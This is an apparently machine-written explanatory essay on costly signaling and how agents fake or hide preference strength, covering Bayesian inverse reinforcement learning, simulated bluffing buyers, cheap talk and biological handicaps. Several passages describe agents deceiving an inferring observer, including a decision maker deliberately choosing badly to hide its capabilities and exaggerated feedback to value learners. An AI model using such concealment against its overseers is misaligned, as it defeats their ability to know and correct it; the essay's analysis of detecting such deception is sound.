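# Costly signaling and the faking of preference strength

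## What preference strength is and why costs seem to reveal it

Preference strength is how much a person, an animal or a machine wants an outcome, measured by what it would give up to get it. Nobody can observe it directly, so observers usually infer it from costs. Someone who pays, waits or takes a risk for a thing probably wants it more than someone who would not. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all rely on some version of this inference. It works reasonably well until the one bearing the cost has a reason to exaggerate or understate how much they want the thing.

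*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. The natural conclusion is that the colleague cares a good deal about coffee. It is less obvious how much the colleague cares, and what an observer has to assume to infer this.

### Ranking and strength

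The walk suggests a ranking of café coffee above machine coffee. Two colleagues can share that ranking even if one would travel much farther than the other for café coffee. If both coffees were free and on the same table, the two colleagues would make the same choice every morning, so their choices wouldn't show whose preference was stronger.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) examined what is lost when language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained using only rankings. Developers typically show a person two answers and ask which is better. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B has slightly better style on two other questions, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though model A is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method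 that uses only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model, however many comparisons it gets.

Counting how often people choose each answer doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements look equally important. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for each improvement, across more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on those amounts predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on rankings. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because a model trained on amounts has an advantage in predicting amounts. The payments were also hypothetical.

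### What one choice can show

$V$ is the extra value of the café coffee over the machine's, and $c$ is the cost of the walk in the same units. A colleague who chooses sensibly walks only if $V$ is at least $c$. The walk therefore gives a lower bound on $V$ but no upper bound, because someone who would have gone thirty blocks still goes only three if that is where the café is. A refusal gives an upper bound. If the café moves to five blocks away and the colleague settles for the machine, $V$ is between the cost of three blocks and the cost of five.

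Survey economists use prices this way when they want a money value for something like cleaner air. *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello, 2001) compares ways of asking people whether they would pay a given price. If someone says yes to one price and no to a higher follow-up price, the most they would pay lies between the two. With well-chosen prices, the follow-up question raises a standard measure of the survey's statistical information roughly fivefold.

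Infants seem to make a similar inference before they can walk. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), 80 infants watched an animated character approach two targets. The character jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one to reach one target, and jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one to reach the other. When both targets were then equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character chose the target it had worked less for (27 seconds on average, against 22). The researchers interpreted the longer looking as surprise. They found the same result with ramps and gaps as with barriers.

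But that is still a ranking inferred from costs. In *What Could Go Wrong*, Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) asked about something closer to strength, which was how much a character liked an object, given the depth of the trench the character was willing to jump. The ratings of 108 adults rose with the depth, but more weakly than their predictions of what the character would do next. Six- and seven-year-olds did not adjust their ratings to the depth. Danger may be harder to interpret than effort, but people seem better at using costs to predict a choice than at inferring the strength of a preference from a choice.

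### The naive inference, with numbers

Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people from a young age assume that others seek the most reward for the least cost. Liu and colleagues write the assumption as

$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

where $U$ is the utility of taking action $A$ to reach outcome $S$, $R$ is the reward of the outcome and $C$ is the cost of the action. Since people don't always take the best option, most models add a noisy choice rule, the softmax:

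$$P(A \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{\sum_{A'} e^{\beta U(A')}}$$

The sum runs over every available action. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option: at zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost never errs. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from the action to the rewards and costs that probably produced it:

$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid R, C)\, P(R, C)$$

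The weight of each possible pair of reward and cost is how plausible the pair was beforehand multiplied by how likely it was to produce the observed action.

In the coffee case, let the walk cost 3, let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose that $V$ is 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability. A colleague with $V = 1$ would make the walk 12% of the time, one with $V = 3$ half the time, and one with $V = 5$ about 88% of the time. Dividing each of these chances by their total, 1.5, gives the updated probabilities after an observer sees the walk, which are 8%, 33% and 59%. The observer's average estimate of $V$ rises from 3 to 4. If the walk had cost 5, the estimate would have risen to about 4.5. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that $V = 1$ approaches zero. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that the choice of a perfectly rational agent becomes an inequality on the reward, which is the floor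 described earlier.

Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring the goals or rewards that would make observed behavior sensible. A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or demonstrations and then acts on the result. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that researchers in IRL and in a branch of economics independently developed closely related models with the same softmax rule. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a system learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

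The inference can go wrong even when the subject is honest. Rawat and Rust stress that many different rewards fit the same behavior. The cost is also uncertain, since walking those three blocks is less of a burden for a colleague who enjoys walking than for one with a bad knee. The colleague may also not know about the free machine. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) handles that last problem by inferring the agent's beliefs, impatience and noisiness along with its preferences. Better data or a richer model can reduce these modeling errors.

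### When the colleague gains from being seen

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that the colleague walks for the coffee. Alon and colleagues point out that this assumption makes the inference naive, because a naive observer assumes that the agent is not acting for the observer's benefit. The assumption is harmless if the observer is just another coffee enthusiast.

Suppose instead that the office manager is watching and will give a coffee allowance to whoever seems to care most. The colleague knows this, and the allowance is worth 4 on the same scale. The net value of walking is now $V + 4 - 3$. A colleague with $V = 1$, who would rarely have walked before, now walks 88% of the time, and those with a higher $V$ almost always do.

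| Extra value of café coffee | Before the walk | After it, if nothing rides on the reading | After it, if the reading is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 8% | 31% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 35% |
| Average estimate | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

A naive manager still estimates 4.0, but the correct figure is 3.1, barely above the manager's initial estimate. The colleague bore the full cost in both cases, so checking that the cost was real would not have caught the error. The cost still sets a minimum, but now on the combined value of the coffee and the allowance, so a perfectly rational colleague's walk would prove only that $V$ is at least −1. A manager who knows about the allowance can avoid the error by including it in the formula, but can't recover the lost information, because keen and indifferent colleagues now behave almost identically. Animal displays raise the same difficulty.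 *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes receivers that must distinguish senders with some quality from senders without it when both send the same signal.

The watcher can also underestimate a preference. If the watcher is the café's owner, deciding how much to charge, looking keen might cost the colleague 4. The colleague with $V = 5$ then walks only 12% of the time and otherwise puts up with the machine. So a missing display is poor evidence of indifference if the sender had a reason to hide. Alon and colleagues study this kind of concealment in a simulated buyer and seller.

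There are hints of this in surveys. Cooper and colleagues report that when people are asked in turn about two prices, their answers to the second sometimes imply a lower value than their answers to the first. One proposed explanation is that the second price turns the survey into a negotiation, so a sensible respondent says no to bring the price down. Another is that respondents suspect the second price is for an inferior version of the good. When Cooper and colleagues announced both prices at the start, the answers became more consistent, which fits both explanations.

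Faking matters more with personalized subsidies, because the estimate of a person's preference strength determines the payment. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that learns from people's choices how large an incentive each of them needs, for instance to take public transport. A traveler who rather likes the bus could drive for a while to pass for a committed driver and collect a bigger subsidy. But the traveler would actually have to drive, and the model counts that sacrifice against the gain. Earlier models let people simply report a false profile, which made manipulation look easier than it would be.

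### Senders, receivers and cheap talk

Game theorists call the colleague the sender and the manager the receiver. A signal is anything the sender does that the receiver treats as evidence. In the standard setup, described in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), the sender knows a hidden fact $\theta$ (here, how much the colleague likes good coffee) and chooses a message $m$. The receiver sees $m$ but not $\theta$, and takes an action $a$. The message is cheap talk if $m$ appears in neither the sender's payoff, $u_S(a, \theta)$, nor the receiver's, $u_R(a, \theta)$, so it costs the sender the same whether it is true or false. Telling the manager "I love good coffee" is cheap talk. The walk is a costly signal because its cost reduces the sender's payoff. By this definition, the hypothetical payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected were also cheap talk, which is probably harmless as long as respondents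 don't care how the model turns out.

Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. An applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If it is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one nothing. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 and the demanding one nothing. Sally has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her true ability and Rayco believes her. This is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

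If a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. She might instead turn to a costly signal, such as an education that a low-ability applicant would not find worth acquiring. Whether the signal separates the two types depends on what a low-ability applicant would lose and gain by faking it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* disputes the common view that the signal must be wasteful to work.

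Sally's two situations differ only in what she wants Rayco to believe. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Observers can ask the same question about actions, such as a walk, a gift or a hunger strike.

### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge a costly display, or to build a value learner that will meet such displays, can work through these questions:

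1. What does the sender gain if the receiver misreads the display, and in which direction? If the answer is nothing, the naive inference is a fair start.
2. Would faking cost a sender who cares little more than it brings in?
3. Has anyone measured those costs, in animals or in the laboratory, or does the display only look expensive?
4. If the display is supposed to show belief or commitment, would the act be costly to someone who lacked it?
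5. When a value learner does the reading, how far can exaggerated feedback move it?
6. Can the designer change the procedure so that exaggeration stops paying?
7. Has AI made the signal cheap since people learned to trust it?
8. If the sender is itself an AI system, what does it actually give up, and does giving that up show a preference?
9. When AI agents, developers or governments signal commitment, what would they lose by going back on it?

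## Working out what the sender gains from being misread

Whether a sender is likely to exaggerate or hide a preference depends on what the receiver will do with the estimate. In the coffee example, the manager's allowance gave the colleague a reason to exaggerate their desire, and the café owner's pricing gave them a reason to hide it. An AI developer who gives more weight to the raters who seem to care most also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. An observer who knows only that a sender is being strategic can't tell whether to revise an estimate of preference strength up or down.

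Let $\hat V$ be the receiver's estimate of how much the sender wants something, and $g(\hat V)$ what the sender gets from the receiver's response. If $g$ rises with $\hat V$, the sender gains by exaggerating the want. If $g$ falls, the sender gains by hiding it, and if $g$ is flat, the sender has no reason to do either. $g$ can also rise and then fall. A house buyer who seems barely interested may never hear from the seller again, but one who seems desperate will probably pay more.

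Several people may also read the same display. If the manager and the café's owner are both watching, the colleague gains 4 by looking keen to the manager but loses 4 by looking keen to the owner. These cancel out, so the colleague walks as often as if nobody were watching. A manager who knew about the allowance but not about the owner would wrongly correct for exaggeration.

### A buyer, a seller and two fruits

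The simulated buyer and seller of Alon and colleagues show in detail how hiding works. The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at one end and an orange at the other, walks to one of them and eats it. The seller watches and then sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer has to buy one of the two. The buyer's total payoff is

$$U_B = [r(i_1) - d(i_1)] + [r(i_3) - m(i_3)]$$

where $i_1$ is the fruit the buyer walks to, $i_3$ is the fruit it buys at the third stage, $r$ is the value of a fruit to the buyer, $d$ is the distance walked and $m$ is the price. The seller earns the price of whatever the buyer buys. It knows the distances but not the values, and starts out treating every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely. To keep things simple, the values of the two fruits always add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices.

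The simplest buyer is naive. It makes each choice separately and gives no thought to the seller. Since the values and distances each add up to 10, the apple's advantage over the orange in the maze comes to $2[r(\text{apple}) - d(\text{apple})]$, so a naive buyer who never makes mistakes takes the apple exactly when it is worth more than the walk. (The simulated buyers use a softmax rule, so they do sometimes make mistakes.)

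The first seller knows that the buyer is naive and applies inverse reinforcement learning to the buyer's choice. If the apple is 8 steps away and the buyer goes for it, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer. The seller then sets the price just under 8, which almost guarantees a sale.

The inference is this precise only because the values add up to 10. Without that constraint, a buyer who walks eight steps to the apple when the orange is two steps away shows only that it values the apple at least 6 more than the orange. It might value the apple at 8 and the orange at 2, or the apple at 20 and the orange at 14.

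### Taking the wrong fruit on purpose

The next buyer works out how the seller will react before choosing. Suppose that the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and that this buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at nothing. Without mistakes, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Fruit taken in the maze | Payoff in the maze | Later price of the orange | Payoff from buying the orange | Total |
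|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 − 9 = 1 | About 9 | About 1 | About 2 |
| Apple | 0 − 1 = −1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A naive buyer would take an apple from one step away if it were worth anything from 1 to 10, so the seller learns very little from the choice. Given that uncertainty, the apple price with the highest expected revenue is 5, which leaves 5 for the orange.

This buyer loses 2 in the maze by taking the unwanted apple but saves 4 at the till. It has the strongest possible preference for the orange, and at these distances every possible buyer does better by taking the apple. In Alon and colleagues' simulation, the bluffing buyer also took the apple regardless of its preferences when the apple was within about two steps.

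The buyer also bluffs in less obvious ways. When the apple is 7 steps away, the buyer takes it more than half the time only if it values the apple above about 7.5, rather than 7. The seller therefore underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and charges less for them. When both fruits are 5 steps away, a buyer who values the apple at 6 takes it only about half the time, but the seller expects the buyer to take it almost always.

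The buyer in the table hides that it wants the orange by pretending to want the apple. In the maze, hiding one preference means faking the other, because the values add up to 10. A real shopper could also pretend to want neither.

### The seller who ignores the bluff

The second seller expects a bluffing buyer. It still uses Bayes' rule, but with the bluffing buyer's behavior in place of the naive buyer's:

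$$p(r \mid a_1) \propto P_{\text{bluffing}}(a_1 \mid r)\, p(r)$$

Here $a_1$ is the choice in the maze. When the apple is one step away, every bluffing buyer takes it, so $P_{\text{bluffing}}$ is the same for every $r$. The seller's belief therefore doesn't change, and the seller prices the two fruits equally. As the apple gets farther away, the buyer has to walk farther to bluff, and the seller charges more for the apple, though the increase is smaller than one would expect from the extra distance.

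Once the apple is farther away than the orange, the seller treats a walk to the apple as very strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because a buyer who wanted to mislead the seller would probably have taken the nearby orange.

So the seller gives less weight to choices that would support the lie and more to choices that would undermine it. The same reasoning should work elsewhere once we know which way the sender would lie. In the table below, the first row follows the simulation and the others apply its reasoning to other cases. The third row covers the bus subsidy that Araldo and colleagues modeled.

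| What the receiver does with the estimate | Likely lie | Behavior to discount | Behavior that still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges keen people more | Hiding the want | Passing up the wanted thing | Going to trouble for it |
| Gives keen people more | Inflating the want | Going to visible trouble for it | Not bothering |
| Pays people to drop a habit, and pays more to those who seem attached to it | Inflating the attachment | Keeping up the habit | Dropping it for very little |
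| Nothing that affects the sender | None | None | All of it |

Alon and colleagues add one more buyer that knows the seller is skeptical, but it has very little room left to mislead the seller. It can manage small ruses when the fruits are about equally far away. In other cases it has to act much like the earlier bluffing buyer, because the seller would otherwise badly overprice the fruit the buyer prefers. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning brings diminishing benefits, at least in settings like this one.

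This helps anyone designing an observer, because each extra level of reasoning multiplies the computation needed. Alon and colleagues also cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels, so modeling one round of bluffing may capture most of what matters.

### Measuring what a choice gives away

Alon and colleagues use two measures from information theory to keep track of all this. Mutual information, $I(r; a_1)$, measures how much the buyer's choice reveals about its preferences on average. If buyers with different preferences behave identically, it is zero. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs after and before seeing the choice:

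$$D_{KL}\big(p(r \mid a_1)\,\|\,p(r)\big) = \sum_r p(r \mid a_1)\, \log_2 \frac{p(r \mid a_1)}{p(r)}$$

The divergence is zero if the seller's belief doesn't change, and it grows as the belief moves or narrows. Mutual information therefore describes the sender's behavior, while the divergence describes how far the receiver treats that behavior as informative.

The coffee example shows why it helps to have both measures. Each is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the colleague gains nothing from looking keen, the choice to walk or stay carries about 0.32 bits of information about how much the colleague likes good coffee, and seeing the walk shifts the manager's belief by about the same amount. When looking keen is worth 4, the choice carries only about 0.04 bits. A naive manager who sees the walk still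 shifts by 0.32 bits, but a manager who knew about the allowance would shift by only 0.002. A receiver is easy to fool when their beliefs shift a lot in response to behavior that carries almost no information.

In the maze, the naive buyer's choice is most informative when the fruits are about equally far away. The bluffing buyer's choice is less informative, especially when one fruit is close. The trusting seller updates its belief after every choice, while the skeptical seller updates less, or not at all when bluffing takes little enough effort.

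### What misplaced suspicion costs

These results come from a simulation of a single three-stage interaction, with no human participants. The buyer has no reputation to protect and no later chance to prove itself. Alon and colleagues leave open how closely humans or other animals would follow the same pattern. Each agent also assumes that the other reasons exactly one level less deeply, so a skeptical seller that meets a naive buyer will disregard good evidence.

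In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined that kind of mismatch in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Some senders make random offers. Others start by offering nothing and raise their offer when the receiver refuses, up to a limit.

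A trusting receiver can usually tell from the first offer whether a sender is making random offers or will raise them when refused. It refuses low offers from the second kind of sender to push them up, but accepts what it can get from a random sender, since refusing wouldn't change anything. A more devious sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, so that it looks random, and then offering the bare minimum for the rest of the game.

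A suspicious receiver expects this trick and does better against the devious sender, but it needs 5 rounds on average to recognize a truly random sender, while the trusting receiver needs 2. It loses more against the simple sender, which would have raised its offers if refused. The suspicious receiver has no such sender in its model, so it mistakes the low offers for random ones and accepts most of them. Because it hardly ever refuses, it never learns that refusing would have worked. It would have lost very little by refusing occasionally to test this.

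Sometimes the observer can't model the sender's trick. In the same game, the devious sender keeps 40% to 70% more than a trusting receiver expects, without the receiver catching on. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, point out that such a receiver can still notice that events don't match its predictions, so they give it an alarm for these mismatches. When the alarm goes off, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and acts defensively, for instance by quitting the game at a loss to itself. In their simulations, this made outcomes more equal and reduced exploitation. If the alarm is too sensitive, though, misplaced suspicion comes back.

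### Learners built for someone who hides their aim

Inverse reinforcement learning normally treats the person it observes as indifferent to the observer, and a cooperative version treats them as a teammate who is trying to help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the opposite. Their example is an attacker on a computer network who may be after payment details or may want to disrupt physical equipment. The attacker knows which, the defender doesn't, and whatever one gains the other loses. The value of the game is

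$$v(s,b) = \max_{\sigma^A} \min_{\sigma^D} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, d_t, s_{t+1}; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ is the attacker's aim, $s$ is the current state of the network and $b$ gives the probability of each possible aim. $R$ is the attacker's reward when the attacker does $a_t$ and the defender does $d_t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\sigma^A$ and $\sigma^D$ are the two strategies. The attacker chooses the strategy that does best against a defender who is trying to minimize the same sum.

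An attacker who heads straight for the payment records gains sooner but reveals their aim. If attackers with either aim would make the same move, seeing it doesn't change the defender's belief $b$, just as the skeptical seller learned nothing when the buyer chose the apple one step away.

The defender also can't apply Bayes' rule without knowing the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues get around this by having the defender solve a related game, in which it tracks one number for each possible aim instead of a probability. In simulated network attacks, the resulting strategies did better than those from earlier methods for learning rewards from several agents.

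Assuming that the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed is a sensible worst case for network security, but it is probably too pessimistic for most costly displays. For example, a shopper and a shopkeeper disagree about the price, but both usually want the sale.

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) takes the point of view of a decision maker who is hiding something from an observer. The observer already knows what the decision maker is trying to maximize and wants to work out its budget, meaning the limit on what it can do or spend. To do this, the observer uses a test from economics that checks whether a series of choices is consistent with getting the most out of a given budget. If a budget passes by a wide margin, the observer can be confident in that guess.

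The decision maker can therefore hide its budget by choosing slightly badly on purpose, so that the true budget passes only narrowly. Let $\gamma_k$ be its true limit in round $k$ and $\tilde\gamma_k$ the limit it acts on instead. Pattanayak and colleagues have it solve

$$\min_{\tilde\gamma} \sum_k (\tilde\gamma_k - \gamma_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(\tilde\gamma) \le (1-\eta)\,\psi(\gamma)$$

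where $\psi$ is the margin and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to hide. At $\eta = 0$ the decision maker behaves normally, and at $\eta = 1$ the true budget no longer passes the test with any margin to spare. The more it hides, the further it has to depart from its real limits. Their application is a radar that accepts a worse signal so that its target can't work out what it is capable of.

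They assume that the observer doesn't know about the masking, and leave the case where it does for later work. Even so, an observer whose method is public should expect that a determined sender can make the wrong answer look plausible, and may give up fairly little to do so.

Better observation can help when behavior is merely ambiguous. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a plan and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger planning patrols and a poacher. It proves that even unlimited observations of the follower's response to one fixed plan can leave the leader unable to choose a good new plan.

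For example, suppose a ranger patrols the north half the time. One poacher gains 10 from going north when the ranger is absent and loses 10 when the ranger is there. A second poacher gains or loses only 2. Both poachers gain nothing on average from going north, so they behave identically. If the ranger stops patrolling the north, the first poacher has five times as much to gain as the second.

The ranger can remedy this by varying the plan, choosing the patrols that will draw the most informative responses from the poacher. After an initial exploration phase, the ranger's loss from not knowing the poacher's true aims shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of further interactions. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In a simulated anti-poaching task, their method roughly matched or beat every alternative they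 tried.

However, they assume that the poacher responds only to today's patrol, with some noise. A poacher who realized that today's choices would shape tomorrow's patrols would be in the same position as the bluffing buyer, and might stay away from the north while the ranger was testing it. Varying the situation still makes a consistent false front harder to keep up, but the guarantee no longer applies.

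### Do people discount effort made for an audience?

People behave differently when they think someone is watching. *Being watched*, a review of research on this audience effect, attributes it largely to people managing their reputations. Observers would therefore be right to discount public behavior somewhat.

The closest experiments test how people judge someone's virtue rather than how much she wants something. *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023) reports 14 online studies with 9,360 participants in total. Each participant read about a woman who had done three generous things, such as donating blood, or three impartial things, such as dividing food fairly. The description presented her behavior as public or private, and participants rated how generous or impartial she was from 0 to 100.

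On average, participants rated the public actors at 72 and the private ones at 82. The gap was larger for generosity (71 against 84) than for impartiality (73 against 80). In two of the studies, some participants read nothing about whether anyone was watching. They rated the generous woman about as highly as the private version and higher than the public one, which suggests that people mark down public generosity rather than give extra credit for private generosity.

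The ten-point gap probably overstates the effect of an audience, though. About half of the participants were also told the woman's motive, which was usually concern for her reputation if she acted in public and her values if she acted in private. The gap was 5.6 points among participants who weren't told her motive, and there was no significant difference between public and private acts among those who were.

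This fits the idea that people treat an audience as a clue to motive and stop relying on it once they know the motive. But the participants judged hypothetical people, and the public descriptions didn't vary how much the woman stood to gain from being seen. So the studies can't show whether people discount more when the sender has more to gain, as the calculations for the buyer and the coffee drinker require. They also can't show whether 5.6 points is too much or too little, since the women had no true level of generosity to compare the ratings with.

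*To know or not to know?* (2015) describes an experiment that did have such a comparison. Some participants could choose whether to look at the payoffs before making a decision, while others predicted what they would do. The predictions were accurate in every condition except one, where observers expected people who had chosen to look at the payoffs to be much more selfish than they were, with an effect size of 23%.

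## Testing whether faking costs more than it brings

An observer who knows what a sender gains from being misread can then compare that gain with the cost of faking. Suppose the organizer of a community workshop has evening slots to give away and wants them to go to people who care about them. A slot is worth 10 to someone who wants it strongly and 4 to someone who wants it weakly. The organizer can't tell them apart, so she offers a slot to anyone who first does a tedious chore.

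If the chore costs 6 on the same scale, someone with a strong preference does it and comes out 4 ahead. Someone with a weak preference would lose 2, so they don't do it. Any cost between 4 and 10 has the same effect. At a lower cost both would do the chore, and at a higher cost neither would.

More generally, let $b_s$ be everything a strong wanter gains by convincing the organizer, and $c_s$ what it costs to do so. Let $b_w$ and $c_w$ be the same amounts for a weak wanter who fakes. The signal separates them if

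$$b_s > c_s \quad \text{and} \quad b_w < c_w$$

The honesty condition requires that the signal be worth sending for people who mean it but not for people who don't. In the workshop, the chore is equally burdensome for everyone, so only the difference in benefits separates the two groups.

The equilibrium cost is what an honest sender incurs when everyone follows the equilibrium. It is 6 for a strong wanter and 0 for a weak one. The cost of cheating is what a weak wanter would incur to pass for a strong one. It is also 6 here, but only because the organizer asks the same of everyone.

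### Adding a reward for looking keen

Now suppose the organizer also gives a membership discount, worth 5 to both kinds of people, to anyone she believes is a strong wanter. Doing the chore now brings a strong wanter 15 and a weak one 9. At a cost of 6, the weak wanter has a net gain of 3, so the chore no longer separates strong wanters from weak ones. To separate them, the organizer would need a chore that costs between 9 and 15.

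The range has moved up by 5, but it is still 6 wide, because the width depends only on how differently the two people value the slot itself. So the organizer needs a fairly good idea of the reward. If she knows only that it lies between 5 and 12, no cost is sure to work. A cost high enough to deter a weak wanter who expects 12 would also deter a strong wanter who expects only 5.

If neither of them values the slot, the discount is their only gain, and it is worth 5 to each. Both will accept any cost below 5 and neither will accept a cost above 5, so no cost separates them. The same is true of a display that people make purely for approval, if they all value the approval equally and the display is equally costly for each of them.

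### When a price selects the wrong person

Unlike the chore, a price rarely burdens everyone equally. Suppose the organizer replaces the chore and the discount with a price of 6 for a slot. The weak wanter is rich and loses only half a point of well-being per unit of money spent, while the strong wanter is poor and loses two points. The rich applicant would lose 3 points for a slot worth 4, so this person buys it. The poor applicant would lose 12 points for a slot worth 10, so this person doesn't buy it.

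Changing the price doesn't help. The rich applicant would pay up to 8 and the poor one up to 5, so both buy below 5 and neither buys above 8. Between 5 and 8, only the rich applicant buys, and that is the wrong person to select.

The rich applicant wants the slot more if desire is measured by how much money each person would give up for it. The poor applicant wants it more only on a scale that accounts for what else the money would have bought, and people disagree about how to construct such a scale. But an observer who ignores this problem will systematically mistake wealth for desire. Asking applicants to spend time instead of money can produce a similar error, because people with a second job or small children find it harder to free up an evening.

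### Making only the fakers pay

The organizer could also ask people how much they want a slot. Suppose she checks one claim in ten and imposes a fine of 50 on anyone she catches exaggerating. Someone who only weakly wants a slot gains 4 by lying but pays 5 on average, so lying leaves them worse off. Someone who strongly wants a slot tells the truth and pays nothing. The equilibrium cost is therefore zero, even though cheating has an expected cost of 5.

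The average penalty is only slightly larger than the gain from lying, though. If the organizer brings back the discount, a lie is worth 9, and she must raise the fine above 90 or check more than 18% of claims. People must also be able to pay the fine. If the checks catch only half of the liars examined, the average penalty falls to 2.5 and lying is profitable even without the discount. If the checks wrongly fail one in five honest applicants, telling the truth costs 1 on average.

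What someone wants is harder to check than a fact. The organizer can't observe people's wants directly, but she can see who turns up. Fraser's *Costly signalling theories* (2011) discusses a prediction by Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom that signals will be cheap and backed by penalties where receivers can easily verify a claim, and costly to produce where they can't.

Fraser is not convinced that the pattern holds. A lion can test a gazelle's speed by chasing it, yet gazelles seem to advertise their speed with leaps that use a lot of energy. A parent bird can't easily verify a chick's hunger, but the main penalty for loud begging may come from outside, from predators that hear it. Biologists still dispute the facts in both cases.

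### Spence, Zahavi, Grafen and Godfray

The workshop's chore works because the benefits differ between senders. Other models put the difference in the costs.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a job market in which some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't see which. Education of level $y$ costs a less productive worker $y$ and a more productive one $y/2$, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Employers pay 2 to workers who reach some level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else.

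Reaching $y^*$ raises anyone's wage by 1. The less productive workers therefore stay away if $y^*$ is above 1, and the more productive ones get the education if $y^*/2$ is below 1. The signal separates them whenever

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

Spence counts time and unpleasantness as costs along with money, and assumes that the total is lower for more productive people. He notes that a signal's cost may fall with one ability but not with another, making the signal informative for some jobs and useless for others. The workshop's price had this problem, because its real cost fell with wealth rather than with desire.

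Even the right pattern of costs may not be enough. If education came only in blocks of 1 or 3, the larger block would cost productive workers more than it earned them, and less productive workers would lose nothing by taking the smaller one to pass as productive. The workshop organizer would have a similar problem if the only chores available cost 3 or 12.

Spence's model also shows that the size of a sacrifice can mislead an observer. Any $y^*$ between 1 and 2 works equally well, so the level a market settles on is partly arbitrary. Spence describes men and women with identical abilities and costs who face different thresholds, 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Productive women then incur a cost of 0.95 to show what productive men show at a cost of 0.55, so the women's larger sacrifice isn't a sign of greater ability.

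The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that features like the peacock's tail act as tests. A huge tail endangers any male that carries it, so a male that has survived with one is probably in good shape. Zahavi called such features handicaps. He later argued that all signals are reliable because they are wasteful, an idea that became known as the handicap principle.

In this first version, every male with the tail bears the same absolute cost. Fraser points out that the relative cost, which is what matters, is still lower for strong males, because the tail takes up a smaller share of their total resources for feeding, mating and everything else. A signal that burdens well-endowed senders less is good evidence of their endowment, which is what a peahen wants to know. The workshop organizer wanted to learn something other than endowment, so the same difference was a source of error for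 her.

Real males grow tails of many sizes, and in 1977 Zahavi suggested that they adjust the signal to what they can afford. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A male of true quality $q$ advertises at level $a$, and females judge his quality to be $p$. His fitness is $w(a,p,q)$. Honest signaling is stable if advertising lowers fitness, a better assessment raises it, and

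$$\frac{\partial w/\partial a}{\partial w/\partial p} \quad \text{increases with } q$$

The numerator is negative and the denominator positive, so the ratio gets closer to zero as $q$ rises. This means a better male loses less for each bit of reputation he gains.

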